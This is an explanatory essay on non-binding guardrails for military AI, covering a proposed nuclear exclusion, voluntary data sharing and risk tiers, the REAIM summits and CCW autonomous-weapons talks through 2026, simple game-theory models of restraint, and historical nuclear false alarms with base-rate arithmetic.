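# Non-binding guardrails for military AI: the nuclear exclusion, voluntary data sharing and risk hierarchies

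## The three proposed measures and where they come from

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that forecasts when an aircraft engine will need repair to weapons that pick their own targets. Governments have disagreed for about a decade over how to limit it. Many want a treaty, and some want an outright ban on weapons that kill without a human decision. Others, mostly states with large AI programmes, think a ban is premature or unachievable and prefer voluntary commitments.

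"Military AI and the urgency of guardrails", a short opinion piece published in the Indian newspaper The Hindu on 19 February 2026, proposes three measures within a non-binding framework. States would keep AI out of decision-making for nuclear forces, share data on their AI development through voluntary confidence-building mechanisms, and agree on a risk hierarchy for military AI, with tiers that impose stricter duties on riskier uses. Vision IAS's *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails* (2026), a digest for candidates in India's civil service examination, lists the same measures and explains the strategy behind them. It says India should promote a non-binding framework now, and that the norms that form around it may later lead to a binding one.

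The case for this approach rests mostly on obstacles to a ban. According to SuperKalam's *Military AI and urgency of guardrails*, another examination digest, the piece argues that civilian and military AI develop in parallel, so outsiders struggle to check whether a state is keeping to a limit. States also expect military gains from AI in everything from logistics to combat, and those that have invested heavily are reluctant to give them up. They also disagree on what an autonomous weapon is. Countries with little AI investment favour binding rules, while technologically advanced ones prefer definitions that leave them the most freedom. Madhavan (2025) had listed nearly the same obstacles in *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*, a report for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

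These are decent reasons to expect that a ban will be hard to get, but weaker reasons to expect the voluntary measures to work. Voluntary measures impose no legal duty and need no ratification, which may reduce states' reluctance to join. But if outsiders cannot inspect a state's software under a treaty, they cannot inspect it under a promise either.

### The systems and the terms

In *Foundations of military AI and India’s strategic imperative*, Pandit and Nahar count autonomous drones, missile guidance, data analysis, logistics and intelligence gathering as military AI. Much of this doesn't involve firing weapons, but debate about limits focuses on weapons that act alone and software that shapes commanders' decisions.

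An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats in the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision, which a person then makes.

People fairly often confuse autonomous weapons with decision support. Carnegie Endowment (2024), for example, lists Saker Scout, Gospel and Kargu-II together as systems with some autonomous capabilities that may already be in use. Saker Scout is a Ukrainian drone and Kargu-II is a Turkish one, but Gospel is Israeli software that proposes targets to human analysts, which makes it decision support under the definitions here. The confusion has some basis, because a recommendation can in effect decide a strike if the person approving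 it has only moments to think. Deccan Herald's *AI warfare* describes the 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran in these terms. The attackers reportedly hit more than a thousand sites and used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to combine intelligence, satellite imagery and targeting data. AI did not fire the weapons, but people had less time to make their assessments.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that govern the use of nuclear weapons, including the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the officers who judge whether a warning is real, the leader who decides, the channel that carries an authenticated order to the crews, and the locks and rules that stop anyone from firing without one. (The abbreviation NC3 adds communications.) AI could enter at any of these points. A nuclear exclusion is a commitment to keep AI out of a stated part of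 this chain, so its effect depends heavily on which part it names. The version in Vision IAS's digest covers decision-making for nuclear forces. SuperKalam's covers any use of AI "with nuclear forces", which, read literally, would rule out using AI to forecast maintenance for a missile submarine.

A text is non-binding when states endorse it publicly without taking on a legal duty to follow it. No parliament has to ratify it, and no court can find a state in breach. The only consequences a government may face for ignoring its commitment are damage to its reputation and other states dropping their own restraint. A non-binding promise can still be very exact, and many treaties contain vague language.

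A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another's intentions. It need not limit any state's forces. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, so that other states would be less likely to mistake an exercise for preparations to invade.

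### The summit in A Coruña

The opinion piece appeared two weeks after the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series. Governments attend alongside companies, academics and civil society groups, and each summit has produced a non-binding text that states can endorse. Reuters reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, published by The Straits Times, that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Spanish text, "Pathways to Action", on 5 February. The United States, China and India did not.

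| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | no | no |

The figures for the first two summits and the record of the two superpowers come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Other accounts differ slightly. A WebJosh news report put The Hague's total at over 60 and noted that India, Brazil and South Africa stayed out. Reuters's wording implies that China endorsed neither earlier text, but RSIS specifically says that China endorsed the 2023 one.

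The opinion piece's figure of 35 endorsing countries is now too low. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), on the website of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are the three with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan's nuclear-armed neighbour, has not endorsed the declaration.

Support still fell between Seoul and A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones observing them. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, and RSIS points to the dispute over Greenland in the weeks before the summit, so some of the drop probably has little to do with AI. The explanation most relevant to the three measures came from Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for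 Disarmament Research, who advised on the process. Afina said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. A nuclear exclusion and an agreed hierarchy would both be more concrete than anything in Pathways to Action.

That is clear from the text itself, which REAIM (2026) published as 28 numbered paragraphs. The endorsing states "invite" governments, industry, academia and civil society to take a series of steps. Some of the verbs are firm ("uphold", "ensure", "maintain") and others are soft ("consider", "encourage"). Some steps restate principles. Military AI should comply with international law, and states and individuals bear responsibility for what happens, never machines. Decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Other steps concern national practice:

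- training operators and commanders before a system goes into use
- testing systems against defined use cases, and reviewing the legality of AI-enabled weapons
- keeping audit trails and a mechanism for reporting incidents
- naming a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer

The Hindu piece goes further than Pathways on all three measures. Pathways does not address nuclear weapons. On information, paragraph 23 covers the voluntary exchange of policies, governance structures and methods for legal review and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security", along with joint exercises, visits and crisis communication. It does not cover data on systems under development, which are more sensitive. On risk, states should "consider" assessments before deployment and update them, but each would presumably use its own method, since Pathways includes no agreement on a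 common ranking.

The opinion piece therefore proposes that India lead on a firmer text than the one it had just declined to endorse. This makes sense only if India objected to the forum or to particular clauses, and it looks much less promising if India was avoiding commitment in general.

### Earlier versions of each measure

The nuclear exclusion had an Indian advocate before 2026. In a 2023 ThePrint article, *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*, the retired general Prakash Menon urged India to make this declaration. His proposal is narrower than the measure in The Hindu because it would still allow AI to advise on nuclear decisions. Even so, Karnad (2023), in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, called the idea foolish and dangerous, arguing that AI was still in its formative stage and nobody yet knew its military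 uses, an objection that could be made to any early limit.

Internationally, the idea has moved back and forth between voluntary and binding forms. According to RSIS (2025), the Seoul text of 2024 stated that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body attached to the summits, recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. ORF (the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank) reports that later that year the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS thinks Pathways to Action leaves the issue out for the same reason, that these states do not want outsiders setting conditions on their arsenals.

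The United States accepted the human-control point in Seoul and voted against the resolution a year later. Its government changed in between, so the reversal doesn't establish that nuclear powers will accept in a summit text what they refuse at the UN. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a student paper from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a shift from multilateral leadership under President Biden to a more isolationist policy under President Trump. Biden's administration had issued its own Political Declaration on military AI at the end of the Hague summit. The record does not show how much of the reversal was due to the wording and how much to the election.

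Voluntary information sharing comes from Cold War confidence-building. USI of India, a military think tank in New Delhi, traces this history up to military AI. The link to South Asia dates back to at least 2020, when a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume on AI and nuclear risk in the region included a chapter that discussed autonomous weapons together with confidence-building and nuclear risk reduction.

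The risk hierarchy closely resembles one in the Takshashila Institution's policy brief *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (November 2025), which ranks weapons in three tiers by autonomy and destructive potential. "Unacceptable risk" covers fully autonomous nuclear weapons, lethal fully autonomous weapons, and systems that can keep learning after deployment. "High risk" covers swarms, semi-autonomous nuclear weapons and fully autonomous non-lethal systems, and "medium risk" covers semi-autonomous weapons in general. Other proposals use five tiers. The labels resemble those of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which exempts military systems.

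Takshashila's brief also anticipated the nuclear exclusion and the later treaty, but not data sharing. It recommended keeping autonomous weapons away from any nuclear strike capability and said India should seek a binding instrument once the norms had spread. Its risk tiers cover only weapons, whereas the Hindu piece proposes a hierarchy for uses of military AI in general, which would have to include targeting software like Gospel.

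### India's own position

India has taken part in these debates from early on. In 2017 it chaired the first group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons under the CCW, according to Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*. It has also been consistently wary of new law. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), writing for Carnegie India, report that the government considers a binding instrument on autonomous weapons premature and existing law adequate.

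The fullest official statement is the Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, a contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI. Indian officials accept "collective global efforts to appropriately regulate" military AI and call human judgement and oversight essential. They want regulation to address "the applications and use" of AI rather than the technology and its components. It should avoid stigmatising the technology, respect national jurisdiction and capacity, and keep access open for development. They also say AI could improve compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. India is developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its own forces, with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The Chief of Defence Staff and the head of India's defence research agency launched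 the framework in October 2024.

The submission does not mention nuclear command, data sharing or risk tiers, but its conditions suggest how each measure would fare. A risk hierarchy fits best because it classifies uses without regulating the underlying technology. A nuclear exclusion also regulates a use, and Indian officers have already made statements consistent with one. Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Vipun Singhal as saying that AI can inform decisions but only humans can exercise judgement. Yet India abstained on Resolution 80/23. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* attributes this to a fear that nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India, would face unequal obligations. If that reading is right, a text that India helped to write, with the same terms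 for every nuclear power, would have better prospects than one written by others.

Of the three measures, sharing data on AI development fits least well, because it concerns the technology more than its use. It would also cover programmes that India has only just begun. Hindustan Times' *Enabling AI to win India's wars* reports that in October 2026 the staff of the Chief of Defence Staff signed a five-year agreement with the Indian company Sarvam AI on research, training and decision support. Sarvam says its national security division will also work on target acquisition.

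## Choosing between a ban, a treaty and a voluntary text

A drafter has to decide what to forbid and, separately, how firmly to bind the states that agree. Much of the public argument confuses these two decisions. A ban puts some weapon or use off limits, while the choice between a treaty and a voluntary text determines legal force. States can put a ban into a voluntary text, as they would with the nuclear exclusion, and they can sign a treaty that forbids nothing and only obliges them to file reports.

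The argument is also almost entirely about autonomous weapons, which overlap only partly with military AI. Some autonomous weapons use no AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect talks on these weapons with the wider talks on military AI. Of the three voluntary measures, only the risk hierarchy would cover autonomous weapons in general, so a state could consistently support all three and a treaty on autonomous weapons.

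### What the three camps want

Few treaty supporters want to ban all autonomous weapons. Most want a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in upholding the laws of war, probably has the clearest version. According to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, the ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

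Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under limits. In a working paper for the expert talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) proposed that they be allowed to attack only military objectives "by nature", a legal term for things like tanks and warships that are military however they are used. A house occupied by fighters is a military objective only because of its use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for binding rules since 2013, would prohibit much the same weapons as the ICRC, namely those that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control.

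Their legal argument is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Yet the law requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and these judgements depend on context. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the American broadcaster NPR that current systems don't understand context as people do and are very likely to misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

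Better technology could weaken that objection, but not the moral one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 that letting machines kill on their own would cross a "moral red line". Campaigners also argue for acting soon, because autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to build and so can spread quickly, including to armed groups and criminals. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges states to open negotiations before armed forces come to depend on these systems.

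India belongs to the camp that wants voluntary norms first. Jack Shanahan, the retired US Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls this approach "voluntary self-regulation". The best argument for it is that a voluntary text can draw in states that would refuse a treaty and cover software that no weapons treaty would. The plan also includes turning the norms into law later, but India's record makes its commitment to that step uncertain. Events in Focus (2026) lists India with Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States as countries that have consistently blocked treaty negotiations. A government would do this whether it wanted voluntary norms as a first step or never wanted binding rules.

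The third camp opposes any new law. Its leading members, the United States and Russia, prefer national guidelines. The United States calls a treaty unnecessary, while India, whose position also leads to a non-binding text, considers one premature.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published in Newsweek, summarises the current American case, which is set out in a working paper of 4 November 2026. US officials argue that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that these weapons have not been shown to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. They say states could adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changes, whereas a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it and so create separate legal regimes. They also say that autonomy, used properly, already reduces the risk to civilians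 compared with weapons that lack it, so a restrictive treaty would lead to more civilian deaths. This is plausible for some weapons (a missile that can distinguish a tank from a bus is better than a shell that can't) but hard to assess for others, since armies publish little about what their autonomous systems hit.

### Where the treaty talks stood at the end of 2026

Two UN bodies deal with the question. The General Assembly includes every member state and decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can write binding protocols, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

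The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The 2023 vote count comes from a United Nations press record, the 2024 count from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the 2025 count from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the latest from Excélsior.

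| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | a report by the Secretary-General |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | talks in New York open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | finished elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | negotiation of an instrument |

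The full Assembly votes again afterwards, and the count can shift a little. In 2025 it adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

Support has stayed about level while the request has become much stronger. Five states voted against in October 2026 (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and China abstained. India voted against in 2023 but not in 2026. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes as calculated ambiguity.

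The 163 votes may include states that are not ready to sign a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 states that support a legally binding instrument and just over 70 that are ready to negotiate from the text drafted by CCW experts. Support falls as the question gets more specific, much as it did at the REAIM summits.

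That draft took three years, and the CCW's expert group adopted it by consensus in the first days of September 2026 as a set of "elements" for an instrument whose legal nature the group left open. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes late-night bargaining over language, in which the United States sought flexibility on human judgement, among other things. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours.

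The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. (Review conferences happen every five years.) The proposals were a long way apart:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Stop Killer Robots wanted these finished in a year, and the ICRC wanted them held in 2027.
- The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument.
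- Russia opposed binding rules. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state backed this.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on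 AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the result pushing the can down the road.

On paper, the outcome is closer to the United States' position on legal force, since it includes no commitment to binding rules, and closer to treaty supporters' position on timing. But the two years will produce only a text and a recommendation, and the consensus rule will still apply in 2028.

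Article 8 of the CCW offers a way round part of that rule. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of parties agree, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 and counts 66 CCW parties that have said they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Two changes of mind would lose the majority, and it is easier for a state to say it is ready to negotiate than to vote for a conference over American and Russian objections. The conference also couldn't make any state ratify the result, so the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. US officials object to that outcome, while campaigners consider it better than waiting.

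### Testing the arguments against a treaty

The lack of agreed definitions was a good argument for a long time, and an opinion piece in The Hindu relied on it, among other obstacles, in February 2026. The United States told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it considered a working definition unnecessary because the law covers every weapon. It also said that states had come to want different outcomes because they disagreed about which weapons were in question.

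The argument has been much weaker since September. The *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, already described a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The version that delegates considered in September depends on what a system "is capable of", as the chair explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed. States had proposed tests based on design purpose or primary function, but the group rejected them.

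The chair also settled a borderline case. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they only give the weapon a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which ones to hit, the selection is autonomous and the system falls within the characterisation.

States agreed to this as a "working characterization", not a legal definition. Turkey put on record that it regards the wording as descriptive, and that the text's references to human control create no new legal standard. Because the test is capability, the category is wide, and a drone with an autonomous mode seems to count even if its crew always fly it by hand. Targeting software that gives an analyst a list of proposed targets falls outside the category because it doesn't engage them. A total ban on the category would cover many weapons that few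 people object to, which makes the two-tier approach more or less unavoidable.

One objection to a ban is that AI is a dual-use technology, so nobody can ban military AI without hampering civilian AI. This is a strong objection to controls on algorithms, chips or training data, and Turkey said in September that it would not read the text as requiring anyone to share source code. It is a weak objection to a rule on weapons. For example, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers outlaws laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies went on using lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser is a distinct device, while autonomy can be a software setting on a drone that a human flew the day before. That makes compliance harder to check, but the difficulty has little to do with the technology's civilian uses.

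The strongest objection to a ban or treaty is that compliance is hard to verify. Observers disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that they were "now being deployed to the battlefield", for example in Ukraine. In November the German news agency DPA reported experts as saying there was no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. Observers disagree partly because they use different definitions, and partly because video of a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it.

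The capability test makes verification somewhat easier. An investigator can show that a drone could choose and hit targets alone by examining the drone itself, and armies regularly capture and dismantle each other's drones. Showing that it did so in a given attack would require logs that the attacker holds. The test's help is limited, however, because a software update can add the capability after inspection. Treaty supporters can fairly reply that most of the laws of war operate without inspectors. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspection system and states have largely complied with it, though lasers that blind people were never very useful to armies.

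None of this favours a voluntary text, which outsiders would find just as hard to check.

**Military advantage.** Breaking Defense (2023) reported that US officials feared a treaty would put the countries that complied with it at a disadvantage. The history of the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives this fear some support. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

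But the states under most pressure do not all reason this way. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. France, a nuclear power with a large arms industry, joined 50 countries in October in calling human control over the use of force urgent. Both positions call for some caution, because a state risks little by supporting a treaty that Russia is certain to block. Any advantage may also be short-lived, because if the weapons are as cheap as campaigners say, a state that develops them first may lead for a few years and then face them in the hands of everyone else, including groups that would never have built them.

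Treaty supporters charge that soft law delays hard law. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that in December 2021, just before the previous review conference, the United States rejected a binding instrument and offered a non-binding "code of conduct". Five years later, it offered five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Had the other states accepted, the non-binding text would have arrived about a decade after the first offer. Given this sequence, it is hard to think the delay is accidental.

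Still, the non-binding offer probably didn't cause the delay. The consensus rule already allowed the United States and Russia to block a treaty, and the offer at most made it more comfortable for them to do so. The offer also led to the Political Declaration of 2023. The text that more than 70 states now want to negotiate from is non-binding too, and it became useful to them because the experts wrote it "without prejudging its nature".

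Turkey accepted the September text while insisting that it should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. A voluntary text that included this condition would deserve the criticism that it delays a treaty, but the criticism mostly wouldn't apply to one that left the treaty question open and set a date for returning to it.

### A game between two states

The case for a voluntary text depends heavily on whether governments really face the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña.

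Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back from some military use of AI or race ahead with it, without seeing the other's decision. Each cares only about its own payoff. The table gives one state's payoffs in two versions of the situation. In the second, which game theorists call a stag hunt, both states do best if both hold back.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
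| It races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other state restrains, racing is worth 5 and restraint 3. If the other state races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing is better in both cases, so the other state's promises make no difference to the choice. A believable promise even makes racing slightly more attractive. If one state thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The advantage of racing is therefore 1 + *p*, which increases as the state trusts the other more.

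In the stag hunt, if a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to restrain will race, since it expects 2.5 from racing and 2.0 from restraint. If something raises its estimate to 80%, it will restrain, since it then expects 2.8 from racing and 3.2 from restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and states end up in one or the other depending on what they expect.

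A pledge can matter in a stag hunt, but only if the other side believes it. A state that secretly plans to race still prefers its rival to show restraint, because its payoff is 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. It would therefore make the same pledge as an honest state. Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990. A bare promise is weak evidence, so *p* rises when a state does things that would be damaging or awkward if it were planning to race, such as publishing orders that bind its own officers or letting foreign officers watch an exercise.

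The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It equals the loss from restraining alone (2 − 0 = 2) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joining a restrained partner (4 − 3 = 1), which gives two-thirds. If the payoff from restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, the loss would be 1 and the threshold would fall to one-half. Drafters can reduce this loss by dividing commitments into small steps or by letting a state suspend them at short notice if its rival breaks them.

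What could a treaty add in the prisoner's dilemma? It could make racing alone pay less. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty worth 4 on a state that other countries catch racing alone, and that they catch it with probability *d*. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 4*d*, which drops below 3 once *d* exceeds one-half. At *d* = 0.75 racing alone is worth 2, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt with a threshold of one-half. With no way to catch a violator, *d* is close to zero, and the treaty leaves the states where a pledge would have left them. That is why verification counts for more than legal form, at least in this model. (Stigma may substitute for detection to some extent, if governments or their officers dislike breaking the law even when nobody would find out. The numbers ignore this.)

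Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile. If the states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each responds to a breach by racing from then on, a state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, while mutual restraint gives it 3 every year. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating if next year's payoff counts at least half as much as this year's. A voluntary arrangement can therefore work without a treaty, provided each state can see a breach.

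Neither game captures the American argument. If autonomy reduces civilian harm, and a state also expects to use it better than its rivals, then that state may be better off when both sides have these weapons than when neither does. It would then not want mutual restraint, and no pledge, treaty or inspection regime would change that. Much of the dispute between the United States and treaty supporters is about these payoffs, so more trust between them wouldn't settle it.

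### Which game each measure resembles

The narrow nuclear exclusion, which keeps AI away from the decision to launch, looks like a stag hunt or something easier. A state that let software launch its missiles would itself risk an accidental war, so it probably gains little by racing alone. In the easier case, a state would restrain itself whatever its rival did, and the pledge would mainly reassure others. The further the exclusion extends into warning and planning software, the closer it comes to a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that fears its rival will understand an attack minutes sooner may see a real advantage in racing alone.

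States' incentives to share information depend on what they are sharing. Sharing data on systems under development is close to a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to see the other's data while withholding its own, and can withhold it without being detected. A state that gives notice of an exercise or an accident also benefits, because its rival is then less likely to mistake a malfunctioning drone for an attack. An exchange that starts with notifications therefore has much better prospects than one that starts with development data, as the Hindu piece proposes.

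Agreeing on the tiers of a risk hierarchy is mostly a coordination problem. States gain if "high risk" means the same thing in Delhi and Beijing, and once a common scale exists, no state gains much by leaving it. They will still disagree over whose scale to adopt, and each will want its own weapons in a low tier. The duties attached to the tiers differ in how much they depend on what rivals do. Testing a logistics program before use places little burden on a state and would be sensible even if no rival did the same. A promise not to field anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which belong in the top tier of Takshashila's brief, is harder to sustain because a state may gain most by racing alone there and violations are hardest to detect. A voluntary text is weakest for such weapons, and a treaty would improve on it only to the extent that it made violators more likely to be caught or the consequences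 for them worse.

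## Why nuclear command is singled out, and how far the evidence reaches

Nuclear command is treated separately from the rest of military AI mainly because a mistake could kill millions of people within an hour, and officials might have only minutes to catch it. Hardly anyone wants a computer to decide on a launch, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep that decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

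The harder question is what to do about the rest of the chain. US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out as follows:

- force management, which covers assigning, training and maintaining the forces
- planning for the use of nuclear weapons
- situation monitoring, which covers collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events, and so in practice includes watching for an attack
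- decision-making, meaning the review and consultation that precede an order
- force direction, which carries out the order and can also stop it or disable weapons

In September 2025, Shanahan reported seeing no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems or into formal decision procedures. But that March, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. So a drafter needs to know which of the five functions the evidence supports protecting.

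### Three false warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. Fighters took off while officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sites reported no missiles. The same fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a failing chip that had replaced zeros with twos in a routine message.

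The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Sunlight on high clouds had probably registered as missile exhaust. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that the Soviet leadership could have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack.

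In all three cases, people compared the alarm with something that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues from the 1979 case that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. A realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so the data alone cannot show that the attack is simulated.

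I think the argument is right for an AI that reads only the computer the tape was loaded into. An AI with its own links to the radars and satellites could have noticed that they showed nothing, much as the officers did.

 The placing of the software matters more here than whether it uses machine learning.

The three cases are weaker evidence against AI than they may seem. Ordinary hardware and conventional programs caused all of them, and the historical record can only include alarms that somebody caught in time. They do show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that independent checks caught the errors.

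In a fourth Soviet case, from the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their article, recounts that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its estimates, which did not depend on a sensor failure, contributed to the scare of November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

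### Why a good classifier still gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a country's sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, missile tests and glints of sunlight, and software labels each one as an attack or not. Suppose it wrongly raises the alarm for 1 in 10,000 of them and never misses a real attack, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. (All these numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

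- False alarms: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade.
- True alarms: 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.
- Share of alarms that are false: 0.1 ÷ 0.101, or about 99%.

The software is right about 99.99% of harmless events, but an officer who sees an alarm should still think it about 99% likely to be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave 91% of alarms false. For half of alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to 1 in a million.

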